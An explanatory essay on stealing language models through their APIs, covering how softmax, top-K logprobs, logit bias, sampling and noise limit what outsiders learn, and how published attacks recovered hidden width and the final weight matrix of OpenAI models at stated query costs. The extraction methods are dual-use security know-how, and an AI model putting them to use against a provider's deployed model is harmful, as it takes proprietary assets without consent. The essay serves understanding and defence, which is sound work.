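# How far softmax outputs and model size protect language models from reconstruction through their APIs

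## What an API returns and what it would mean to invert a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The largest models have many billions of them. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let outsiders use their strongest models through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends text to the company's servers, which run the model and send back an answer while the weights stay on the servers.

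Companies have a commercial motive for secrecy, since a competitor with the weights could run the model without paying to train it. They also give safety reasons. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld even the size of GPT-4 from its technical report. A model is generally easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it.

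A language model computes every answer from its weights, so its answers carry some information about them. Researchers have studied how much an outsider can learn this way since at least 2016, in work called model stealing or model extraction. One claim is that an outsider can learn little about a language model, because a function called softmax obscures the scores at the model's output and because there are too many parameters to solve for. To judge that claim, we need to know what happens between the weights and the user, and to decide what would count as reconstructing a model.

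### From a prompt to the next token

A language model given the prompt "The capital of France is" first splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word or part of one. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, whose size is V. Meta's original LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000.

The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the vector at each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector for "is" can come to reflect "capital" and "France". A small neural network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, called the hidden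 vector, to predict the next token. The hidden vector's length d, called the hidden dimension, ranged from 4,096 to 8,192 across the LLaMA models, which is much smaller than V.

The model now uses one last weight matrix, the output matrix W, to turn the d numbers in the hidden vector into a score for each of V tokens. W has V rows, one for each token, and d columns. Multiplying the entries in a token's row by the matching entries of the hidden vector and adding up the products gives that token's raw score, called its logit. Logits can be any size and either sign, so softmax converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

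In one line, the whole computation is

p = softmax(W g(x))

where

- x is the prompt, as a sequence of tokens;
- g is everything in the model up to and including the last transformer layer, and g(x) is the hidden vector of length d;
- W is the output matrix, so that W g(x) is the list of V logits;
- softmax turns a list of logits z into probabilities, the i-th being exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V));
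- p is the resulting list of V probabilities, one for each possible next token.

Finally, the serving software picks a token at random according to p (very probably "Paris"), appends it to the prompt and runs the model again to get the next token. A 500-token answer takes 500 of these rounds.

W is much smaller than g. In the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion parameters, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, less than 2 percent of the total. Nearly all the other parameters are in the several dozen layers of g, which are further from the output the user sees.

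### What comes back to the user

An API could in principle return all of p at every step. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) observe that most APIs do not, probably because a list of 100,000 numbers per token is expensive to send and contains a lot of information that companies may not want to give away. Complete lists of raw logits are even rarer, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API provided them.

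Some APIs return probabilities for only the K most likely tokens, a practice known as top-K truncation. They report these as logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, gives an example in which a model has to label a restaurant review. The token "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" has −4.8219 and "Negative" has −5.6293. These correspond to probabilities of roughly 97.9, 0.8 and 0.4 percent. They add up to about 99 percent, and the list does not show how the remaining 1 percent is spread over other tokens.

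According to Google's guide, Gemini 2.5 Flash can return between 1 and 20 alternative tokens per step. OpenAI sets the same maximum of 20, according to its reference page *Create chat completion*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 20 alternatives are one in every 5,000 tokens.

Many APIs return only text. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets software written for OpenAI's API run on Claude models. The service ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that part of the response empty. OpenAI has moved in this direction with its strongest models. *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the logprob settings from a request unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so the amount an outsider can see varies even among one company's models.

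Users can also influence the output numbers through a logit bias, an amount that the API adds to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. If b is the list of these amounts, the model's output becomes softmax(W g(x) + b). OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes effectively ban or force a token. Developers use this setting for tasks such as keeping a word out of an answer, but a user who raises a token's score can also affect which tokens appear in the top K. Anthropic's compatibility service ignores this setting too.

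### Three things "inverting a model" can mean

Inverting a function means working back from its output to whatever produced it. For a language model, this could mean at least three things, and people who disagree about whether models are safe from reconstruction sometimes have different meanings in mind.

The most literal kind of inversion is parameter recovery, which means working out the weights as far as the outputs determine them. Recovery can be partial. Carlini and colleagues recovered W, up to an unavoidable ambiguity, for two older OpenAI models, which gave them precise facts about the models but not a model they could run.

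A less literal goal is functional equivalence, where the outsider wants a second model whose outputs match the original's on every possible input, whatever its weights. Recovering all the parameters would achieve this, but it isn't necessary, since a network built quite differently might compute the same function. Functional equivalence is also hard to confirm. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) proved in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that testing two neural networks for it is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

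Another goal is to copy a model's useful behaviour. Someone who wants a cheap coding assistant needs a model that codes about as well as the original, even if it phrases its comments differently. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation, describes this kind of threat, in which an attacker collects thousands of question-and-answer pairs from a target model and trains a copycat on them for a fraction of the original cost. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

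Jagielski and colleagues' distinction between fidelity and accuracy separates the last two goals. Fidelity is how closely a copy's answers match the original model's, while accuracy is how often they are correct. If the original gives the wrong year for a treaty, a copy with high fidelity gives the same wrong year, and a copy with high accuracy gives the right one. The two goals therefore conflict for any model that makes mistakes.

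The meaning of "fidelity" has shifted a little since. Jagielski and colleagues measured it over a chosen range of inputs, for example by how often two image classifiers give the same label to ordinary photographs, and treated functional equivalence as the limiting case in which the two agree on every input. For language models, Carlini and colleagues use the word only for the limiting case. A high-fidelity copy should match the target on all valid inputs, at least approximately, while an accurate copy should match its performance in some particular domain. The looser measure can overstate how closely a copy matches its target, because two models might agree on every question in a test set and still differ on an unusual prompt outside it.

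The gap between these goals in practice depends on the method. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the copyists had the target's own training data and training settings, far more than any API customer has. Their copy still agreed with the target on at most 93.4 percent of inputs, which may be enough for someone selling a cheap imitation but is far from functional equivalence.

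The goals also suit different attackers. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants the model's value without the expense of making it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a private replica for preparing attacks on the original. Accuracy is usually enough for theft, but fidelity matters more for reconnaissance because a weakness found in the replica is only useful if the original shares it.

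"Language model inversion" is also the established name for a separate problem, recovering someone's hidden prompt, rather than the model's weights, from a model's outputs. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) posed this problem for next-token probabilities, and *PTP* (2026) studies it for response text. Progress has been quick. In one case, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) raised the rate of exact recovery from 17 to 60 percent.

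### Why the exact weights are out of reach

Parameter recovery, as described above, means recovering the weights only as far as the outputs determine them. The outputs never determine the weights completely, as a network with two neurons shows.

The network takes a single number as input and has two neurons, A and B. Each neuron multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' contributions. Neuron A has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, while neuron B has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 5. For an input of 4, A contributes 24 and B contributes nothing, so the output is 24. For an input of −1, A contributes nothing and B contributes 5, so the output is 5.

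If we now swap the neurons, so that B's weights come first in the file and A's second, every entry in the file changes. The outputs are still 24 and 5, and they also stay the same for every other input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same argument for a layer of any width. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each layer of a language model has thousands of neurons.

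A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves every output the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known kinds. If θ stands for all of a network's weights and f(θ, x) for its output on input x, a transformation T is a symmetry when f(T(θ), x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every x. Reordering is one example, and rescaling is another. In the little network above, multiplying A's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the outputs unchanged. Any positive factor works, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same function. Attention has a larger set of symmetries. It computes its scores from the product of two weight matrices, so one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and adjust the second to cancel the change.

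Different networks can give identical outputs on every input, and no number of queries can tell such networks apart. Jagielski and colleagues therefore call recovering the exact weights a "strawman". An outsider who sees only inputs and outputs can at most learn which family of equivalent networks the target belongs to and obtain one member of that family.

This limits what an attacker can learn, but it gives the company very little protection. A thief who recovers the neurons in the wrong order still has a model that works exactly as well as the original. When researchers report recovering weights "up to symmetry", the qualification does not mean that they missed anything of value.

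### The claim in three premises

The claim that language models are safe from reconstruction through their APIs can now be put more exactly. It rests on three premises:

1. Softmax hides information. The user sees probabilities at best, never the logits, and different lists of logits can produce the same probabilities.
2. Size makes recovery too costly. Even if the outputs did determine the weights up to symmetry, an outsider would have to pay for enough queries, and then do enough computation, to pin down billions of unknowns. Carlini and colleagues include size among their reasons why methods that work on small networks fail on production language models, which are "orders-of-magnitude larger" than any network extracted before.
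3. API restrictions hide most of what is left. Twenty logprobs out of 100,000 is a narrow view, and text alone is narrower.

Softmax, the cost of reconstruction and API restrictions call for different kinds of evidence. Softmax is a fixed formula, so mathematics can establish what information it removes. The cost of reconstruction depends on the best known method, and a better one could lower it. Companies can tighten or loosen API restrictions at any time, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to them. In concurrent work on the same problem, Finlayson and colleagues warned that closed APIs may give companies "a false sense of security".

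The premises also matter more for some of the three goals than for others. All of them make it harder to recover parameters. They matter much less to someone who only wants to copy useful behaviour, because that person can use the good answers the API provides without needing the logits or the weights.

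## What the softmax removes and what it keeps

Different lists of logits can produce the same probabilities, but only if they differ by a constant added to every logit. The first premise, that softmax hides the logits, is therefore true only of that constant.

In the earlier example, three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to every logit gives 7, 6 and 5. This multiplies each exponential, and therefore their total, by e⁵, or about 148. The factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities stay the same.

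The same thing happens with any logits and any constant c:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = eᶜ exp(zᵢ) / (eᶜ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sums run over all V tokens. Mathematicians call this property shift invariance, and programmers depend on it to keep exponentials within the range a computer can store. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) explains that exponentials quickly exceed that range. In fp16, a common 16-bit number format, this happens for any logit above about 11. Standard software therefore subtracts the largest logit from every logit before computing exponentials, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

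Softmax discards nothing else. Taking the logarithm of its formula gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the last term is the same for every token. The logprobs are just the logits with one number subtracted from all of them. In the example that number is log 11.107, or 2.408, so the logprobs are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. The gaps between them are 1 and 1, as they were between the logits. Two lists of logits with the same probabilities must have the same gaps, so they can differ only by a constant. With a vocabulary of 100,000, softmax removes one number for each token the model predicts and keeps 99,999 differences.

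Someone copying the model doesn't need the missing number. The model picks its next token from the probabilities, which don't depend on the overall level of the logits. In terms of the weights, softmax adds one more symmetry. If we add the same d numbers to every row of the output matrix W, all the logits for a given prompt shift by the same amount and every output stays the same. For the smallest LLaMA model, this leaves 4,096 numbers undetermined in a matrix of 131 million, and any choice of them works equally well.

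### Undoing softmax with a logarithm

Logits are easier to compare across prompts if we fix the missing constant by convention. This is usually done by centring, which means subtracting the mean of the logits so that they average zero. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and become 1, 0 and −1. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 have a mean of 6 and also become 1, 0 and −1.

An observer who has only the probabilities can get the same result with the centred log-ratio transform, a tool that statisticians developed for data about proportions, such as the share of each mineral in a rock:

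clr(p)ᵢ = log pᵢ − (1/V) Σⱼ log pⱼ

The calculation takes the logarithm of every probability and subtracts the average of those logarithms from each one. The three logprobs in the example average −1.408, so the results are 1, 0 and −1.

This is why Finlayson and colleagues can treat softmax as a one-to-one map. Each list of logits that averages zero produces its own set of probabilities, and the transform recovers the list from those probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) uses the same fact in a form that suits APIs: centring the logprobs gives exactly the same result as centring the logits.

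The map also preserves addition of logits. Adding two lists of logits has the same effect as multiplying the two sets of probabilities token by token and rescaling to sum to one. For example, doubling the logits in the example to 4, 2 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and so does squaring the original three probabilities and rescaling. The logits come from multiplying W by a vector, which limits them to a space of d dimensions. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, remains after the softmax, as does any other pattern the multiplication imposes on the logits.

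### The softmax inside attention

All this concerns the softmax at the model's output. Transformers also use softmax in the attention of every layer, for a different purpose. When a layer updates the vector at one position, attention gives a score to each position it can draw on, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the layer combines their vectors with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

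As before, the logarithms of the attention weights would give the gaps between the scores. But the API never reports these weights. The layer passes on only a weighted sum of vectors, which later layers transform many times before it affects a logit. An outsider would have to separate the weights from the vectors without knowing either. Attention is hard to extract because the softmax's results stay hidden inside the network, so the claim that "softmax can't be inverted" is much stronger for attention than for the output layer.

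### Missing and rounded probabilities

The output softmax hinders anyone who sees only some of the probabilities, because dividing by the total makes each probability depend on every logit. If the third logit in the example rises from 0 to 3 and the others stay the same, the first token's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.245, although its logit is still 2. Someone who saw only that token's probability could not tell whether its logit had fallen or another token's had risen.

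Someone who sees the probabilities of both of the first two tokens learns more, because their ratio is still 2.72, or e¹, so the gap between their logits is still 1. Similarly, an API that lists the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens reveals the 19 gaps between their logits, but only the combined probability of the tokens it leaves out.

Rounding can also destroy information. According to Blanchard and colleagues' figures, the smallest positive number that fp16 can hold is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. After the software subtracts the largest logit from every logit, the exponential of any logit that was more than about 17 below the largest rounds to zero. Two tokens whose logits are 20 and 30 below the largest would both get a probability of zero, although their logits imply that the first is 22,000 times more likely than the second. With 32-bit numbers, the cut-off is about 103 below the largest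 logit.

Software can avoid this loss by never computing the tiny probability at all. *TwinTURBO* (2025) gives the standard rearrangement, which works out the logprob directly from the logits:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − max(z) − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − max(z))

The two unlikely tokens then have logprobs of roughly −20 and −30, which are easy to store but may still be rounded slightly. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, numbers near 30 come in steps of 0.125. The precision an observer loses to rounding therefore depends on how the company's software computes and stores the results, and softmax itself requires none of this loss.

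### Seeing only the text

Sampling removes much more information. An observer who sees only text gets one random draw from each list of probabilities. If the model in the example responds to the same prompt 1,000 times, its three tokens should appear about 665, 245 and 90 times. The logarithm of 665/245 is about 1, so the counts reveal the gap between the first two logits, with a typical error of about 0.07. Text alone can therefore reveal the logits of likely tokens, but slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many draws.

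Estimating an unlikely token's probability by sampling takes many draws. Suppose the vocabulary has a fourth token with a logit of −11.4, which gives it a probability of about one in a million. A thousand draws have only a 0.1 percent chance of including it. It would take about 3 million draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, and about 100 million to estimate its probability to within about 10 percent. An API that reported its logprob would give the same information in one number, −13.8.

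A fifth token with a logit of −16.4 would have a probability of about one in 150 million. After 1,000 draws, an observer would almost certainly have seen neither the fourth token nor the fifth and could not tell them apart, even though their logits are further apart than those of any two of the first three.

Most of a real vocabulary is in this position. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten most likely tokens at each step for several open models and found that roughly 90 percent of the probabilities were below 0.1. Often a single token has nearly all the probability, for example when it completes a word the model has already begun. Ordinary use reveals even less than repeated sampling does, because a 500-token answer gives one draw from each of 500 different lists.

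Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, offer some evidence of how much more information logprobs carry than response text. They wanted a cheap way to detect when a provider changes a model without announcing it. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check using logprobs would cost $0.14 a year. Two methods that used the text of responses would cost $146 and $332, and both were worse at telling altered models from the originals.

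### Temperature and noise

Many APIs have a temperature setting T, which divides the logits before the softmax, so that p = softmax(z / T). With T = 2, the example's logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the gaps between their logits halve. An observer who knows T can multiply by it to recover the original gaps, while one who doesn't will get every gap wrong by the same factor, as long as T stays constant.

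The temperature setting may not affect the reported logprobs at all. By default, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns logprobs from before any temperature scaling, according to its *v1 guide*. They can therefore differ from the probabilities it uses to pick a token.

Temperature matters more to someone who sees only text. At T = 0.5, the probability of the one-in-a-million token falls to two in a trillion. T = 0 by convention means always choosing the most likely token, so repeating a prompt 1,000 times would ideally produce the same token every time and reveal only which logit is largest.

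Identical requests often return slightly different logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and each token's logprob kept fluctuating around its average. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the servers are. Computers round their results as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which they add numbers. Companies can prevent this, but doing so slows the servers down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for one open-source serving program.

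Fu and colleagues measured the noise by running each prompt 50 times. The logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount, which is a quarter of it when p is 0.5 and about a thousandth when p is 0.001.

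This damping does not protect the model, because taking the logarithm reverses it. An unlikely token's logprob moves almost one for one with its logit, so an observer with precise logprobs sees the noise at about the size it had in the logits and can reduce it by averaging.

Averaging seems to work well. Chauvin and colleagues compared averages of ten responses from each version of a model, and could detect changes as small as a single step of further training. Noticing that a model has changed is far easier than working out its weights, so recovery might well need much cleaner numbers. Finlayson and colleagues' 2024 work gives a better idea of how many extra requests noise makes necessary. They found that OpenAI's API gave varying results for identical requests, and they treated it as choosing at random among a few slightly different versions of the model. With four versions, their estimate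 of the requests needed for one full list of probabilities rose about fivefold, from 25,000 to 133,000, which is still feasible.

Averaging also requires the model to stay the same in the meantime. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

### How much protection is left

The first premise is false for an observer who has the full list of probabilities at good precision. Softmax then removes only one number per token, which the observer doesn't need, and the remaining errors come from rounding and noise. But companies rarely provide the full list, and almost all the protection that people attribute to softmax comes from what the API withholds. When Chauvin and colleagues requested logprobs from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 164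 returned any, and none returned more than 20 per token.

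## How the output layer reveals a model's width and last weight matrix

An outsider with complete lists of logprobs for enough different prompts could work out the model's hidden dimension d, also called its width, and most of its output matrix W. This is possible because W turns d numbers into V numbers, and V is much larger than d.

### Why the logits fill only d dimensions

The smallest example has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden vector with a single entry, so V = 3 and d = 1. W is then one column of three numbers, say 2, 1 and 0. If the hidden vector's entry is 1, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example. An entry of 3 gives logits of 6, 3 and 0, and an entry of −1 gives logits of −2, −1 and 0.

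Each list of three logits is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per token. All the points this model can produce lie on one straight line through the origin. The layers before W can only move the point along that line, however large and complicated they are. The second token's logit is always halfway between the other two, so no prompt can produce logits of 0, 1 and 0 or make the second token the most likely one.

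With d = 2, W has two columns. Every list of logits is some amount of the first column plus some amount of the second, so the points lie on a plane. For any d,

W h = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

where h is the hidden vector g(x), h₁ to h_d are its entries, and w₁ to w_d are the columns of W, each with V entries. Every list of logits combines the same d columns, so all the lists together fill a space of at most d dimensions. That is the whole proof. In the language of linear algebra, W has rank at most d. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the smallest LLaMA model's width of 4,096, about seven-eighths of the dimensions in which the logits could vary stay empty.

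This restriction is the softmax bottleneck. It remains after the softmax, so an observer can find it in logprobs as well.

Collecting the complete list of logits for one prompt after another reveals d. At first, no list is a linear combination of the earlier ones. Once there are d independent lists, every later list is a combination of them. In the three-token model, this happens after a single list, since all the others are multiples of it. Carlini and colleagues state in a lemma that the number of independent lists never exceeds d, and that it equals d as long as W and the hidden vectors use all d dimensions.

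Rounding makes the dimensions harder to count because it moves every list slightly off the space it would otherwise lie in. Researchers therefore look at singular values, which measure how much the lists vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The first d should be large and the rest close to zero. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) tested this on a toy model with a width of 64, and the singular values fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th. When Khilar added random noise about as large as the logits themselves, the drop shrank to a factor of 2.6 but still came after the 64th value. Estimates of W were less robust, with errors that grew in proportion to the noise.

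### Earlier work on the output layer

Yang, Dai and colleagues named the bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), which was concerned with how well language models could predict text. They imagined a table of the true log-probabilities of a language, with a row for every context and a column for every word. If the rank of this table is greater than d + 1, a model of width d must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, however good its other layers are.

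Yang and colleagues suspected that the true rank is very high, because the next word depends on subtle differences in context. For example, "north" often comes before "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. Widths at the time were typically in the hundreds, while the rank could be as high as the vocabulary size, around 100,000. They conceded that this was hard to prove. To remove the limit on rank, they averaged the probabilities from several softmaxes. On a standard test, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from the previous best of 51.1 to 47.7.

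Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) came closer to model stealing in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, which studied classifiers that sort texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative reviews. A company can build one cheaply by adding a private final layer to a public encoder, a model that turns a text into a hidden vector. Anyone can run the encoder to compute a text's hidden vector. The classifier's answers then give linear equations in which only the final layer's weights are unknown. With enough equations, an attacker can solve for those weights, except for the shift that softmax always leaves undetermined.

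When the company had left the encoder unchanged, the rebuilt classifiers gave the same label as the originals on every test input. For an encoder with a width of 768, this took at most 1,536 queries. When the company had trained the encoder further, the public version's hidden vectors were only approximately right. Agreement fell as the extra training became more intense, although some copies still matched the original on up to 82 percent of inputs.

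The hidden vectors of a production language model are as secret as W, so an outsider knows only the product of the two. The outsider can still use the bottleneck, because a language model's complete output contains many more numbers than the width d. A classifier with two categories returns only two numbers, far fewer than d, so its outputs don't reveal the width.

### Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's models

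Carlini and colleagues had the idea of exploiting this in 2020. According to their own account, they saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They first checked it on six open models whose weights anyone can inspect:

| Model | True width | Width found from outputs | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
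| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last column gives the typical difference between corresponding entries of the recovered and true matrices, after aligning the two as closely as possible. Random weights would give an error of about 2 × 10⁻², 30 to 670 times larger than the errors listed. The alignment has d² adjustable numbers, too few to explain the close match to the V × d entries of W. For LLaMA 7B, W has nearly eight entries for every adjustable number.

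Five of the six estimated widths are within one of the true value. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was off by 11, so Carlini and colleagues examined 10,000 of the model's hidden vectors directly. At the model's default precision, the vectors varied in only 757 directions. At 64-bit precision they varied in all 768, but only very slightly in about a dozen of them. The estimate was therefore correct for the number of dimensions the model uses in practice, which can be smaller than its designed width. Khilar got the same effect in the toy model by confining its hidden vectors to fewer dimensions.

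The team then turned to five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024, with the company's permission:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

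OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It had never confirmed the widths of the first three models, but it had since retired those models and saw no harm in publishing their widths. It asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures, and they agreed and also deleted the data they had collected.

The team recovered W for ada and babbage, with errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴, similar to those for the two GPT-2 models. According to the paper's detailed results, they did not recover W for the other three models, in order to protect the weights, and only estimated the cost. One sentence elsewhere in the paper suggests that they recovered it for all five.

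Carlini and colleagues describe this as the first time anyone had extracted precise information about a deployed transformer. Before that, outsiders guessed the sizes of OpenAI's models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models of known size. The new evidence is unusually strong because OpenAI checked the results.

The outputs of ada and babbage also showed that both models use a form of normalisation called LayerNorm. Most language models normalise, or rescale, the hidden vector just before multiplying it by W. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension of variation, while a simpler form, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. The team detected the missing dimension in both models' outputs.

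### GPT-3.5 Turbo's width and size

Finlayson and colleagues developed a very similar method at the same time and published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. They first tried the method on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at the model's width each time. They then examined nearly 6,000 complete outputs from the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI served in February 2024, and the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650.

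They nevertheless guessed that the true width was 4,096. They reasoned that designers usually choose powers of two and that faulty data can only raise the measured width, since each corrupted output is likely to add a dimension. About 504 corrupted outputs, or 8 percent of the total, would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

The forum post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* argues for a width of 4,608 instead. This is 9 × 512, a convenient size for Nvidia's A100 chips, which divide a large matrix multiplication among 108 processing units (also a multiple of nine). The writer gave that width about even odds.

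The figure of 4,608 falls within the measured range even if no outputs were corrupted. OpenAI confirmed a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, which weakens the case for preferring a power of two. But the argument from hardware is also circumstantial, and OpenAI has confirmed neither number. It privately confirmed widths to Carlini and colleagues, but for other versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so those might not settle the question.

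The width alone does not determine the number of parameters. A transformer layer consists mostly of matrices whose sides are d or a small multiple of it, so d gives a rough size for one layer, but the output layer does not reveal how many layers there are. Finlayson and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 have about that many, and models that are unusually wide or narrow for their size often perform worse.

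The total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for any one token. Adding experts adds parameters without changing the width. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models with published weights. Both have a width of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so their output matrices have the same shape. The larger has 36 layers with 128 experts each and 116.8 billion parameters in total. The smaller has 24 layers with 32 experts each and 20.9 billion parameters. An outsider who measured both widths could not tell from them that one model is more than five times the size of the other.

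### Why W stays partly unknown

The three-token model also shows why outputs never determine W completely. If W is the column 2, 1, 0, a hidden value of 3 gives logits of 6, 3 and 0. The column 4, 2, 0 gives the same logits with a hidden value of 1.5. A model with the doubled column therefore produces identical outputs for every prompt if its earlier layers halve every hidden value. An observer can find the line on which the logits lie, but not the scale of the column.

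With more dimensions there are more ways to trade changes in W against changes in the hidden vector. For any invertible d × d matrix G,

W g(x) = (W G)(G⁻¹ g(x))

so W with the hidden vectors g(x) gives the same logits as WG with the hidden vectors G⁻¹g(x). What Carlini and colleagues recovered for ada and babbage was WG for some unknown G. The columns of WG span the same space as the columns of W, but each one is an unknown mixture of the originals. For LLaMA 65B, G would have about 67 million entries, compared with 262 million in W, so roughly a quarter of the information in the matrix would be missing.

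Better methods could recover some of G, but never all of it. Carlini and colleagues proved that in all the common transformer designs, one can rotate the hidden vector, undo the rotation in W and adjust the other layers to match, without changing any output. No number of queries can therefore reveal which rotated version the company uses. This ambiguity accounts for about half of the unknown numbers in G. The outputs determine the other half, because normalisation confines the logits to a high-dimensional ellipse, but the team had no efficient way to extract it.

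Quantisation might provide another clue in practice. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, so it has to be one of a small set of values. Almost every choice of G would give a matrix with entries that fall between those values. In principle, an outsider could search for the one version whose entries all fit and obtain a nearly exact copy of W. Carlini and colleagues point out that this kind of problem is NP-hard in general and that some modern cryptography is based on similar problems. They leave the question open because particular cases might still be easy.

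The clue would not help if the company quantises other parts of the model but not W. The gpt-oss models seem to be an example. OpenAI describes quantising the experts' weights, which make up more than 90 percent of the parameters and do not include W.

An attacker also can't use the recovered matrix, WG, by itself. It works only with hidden vectors transformed to match it, and the attacker doesn't have the layers that produce those vectors.

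### Recognising a model by its outputs

The space that a model's logits fill can also identify the model. Two models with the same vocabulary and width will almost never fill the same space, just as two random lines through the origin will almost never coincide. A complete list of logits from one model will then lie outside the other's space. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on snapshots of Pythia saved during training. An output from the snapshot at step 120,000 fitted only that snapshot's space, and not even those of the snapshots immediately before and after it. The test does not require the prompt that produced the output.

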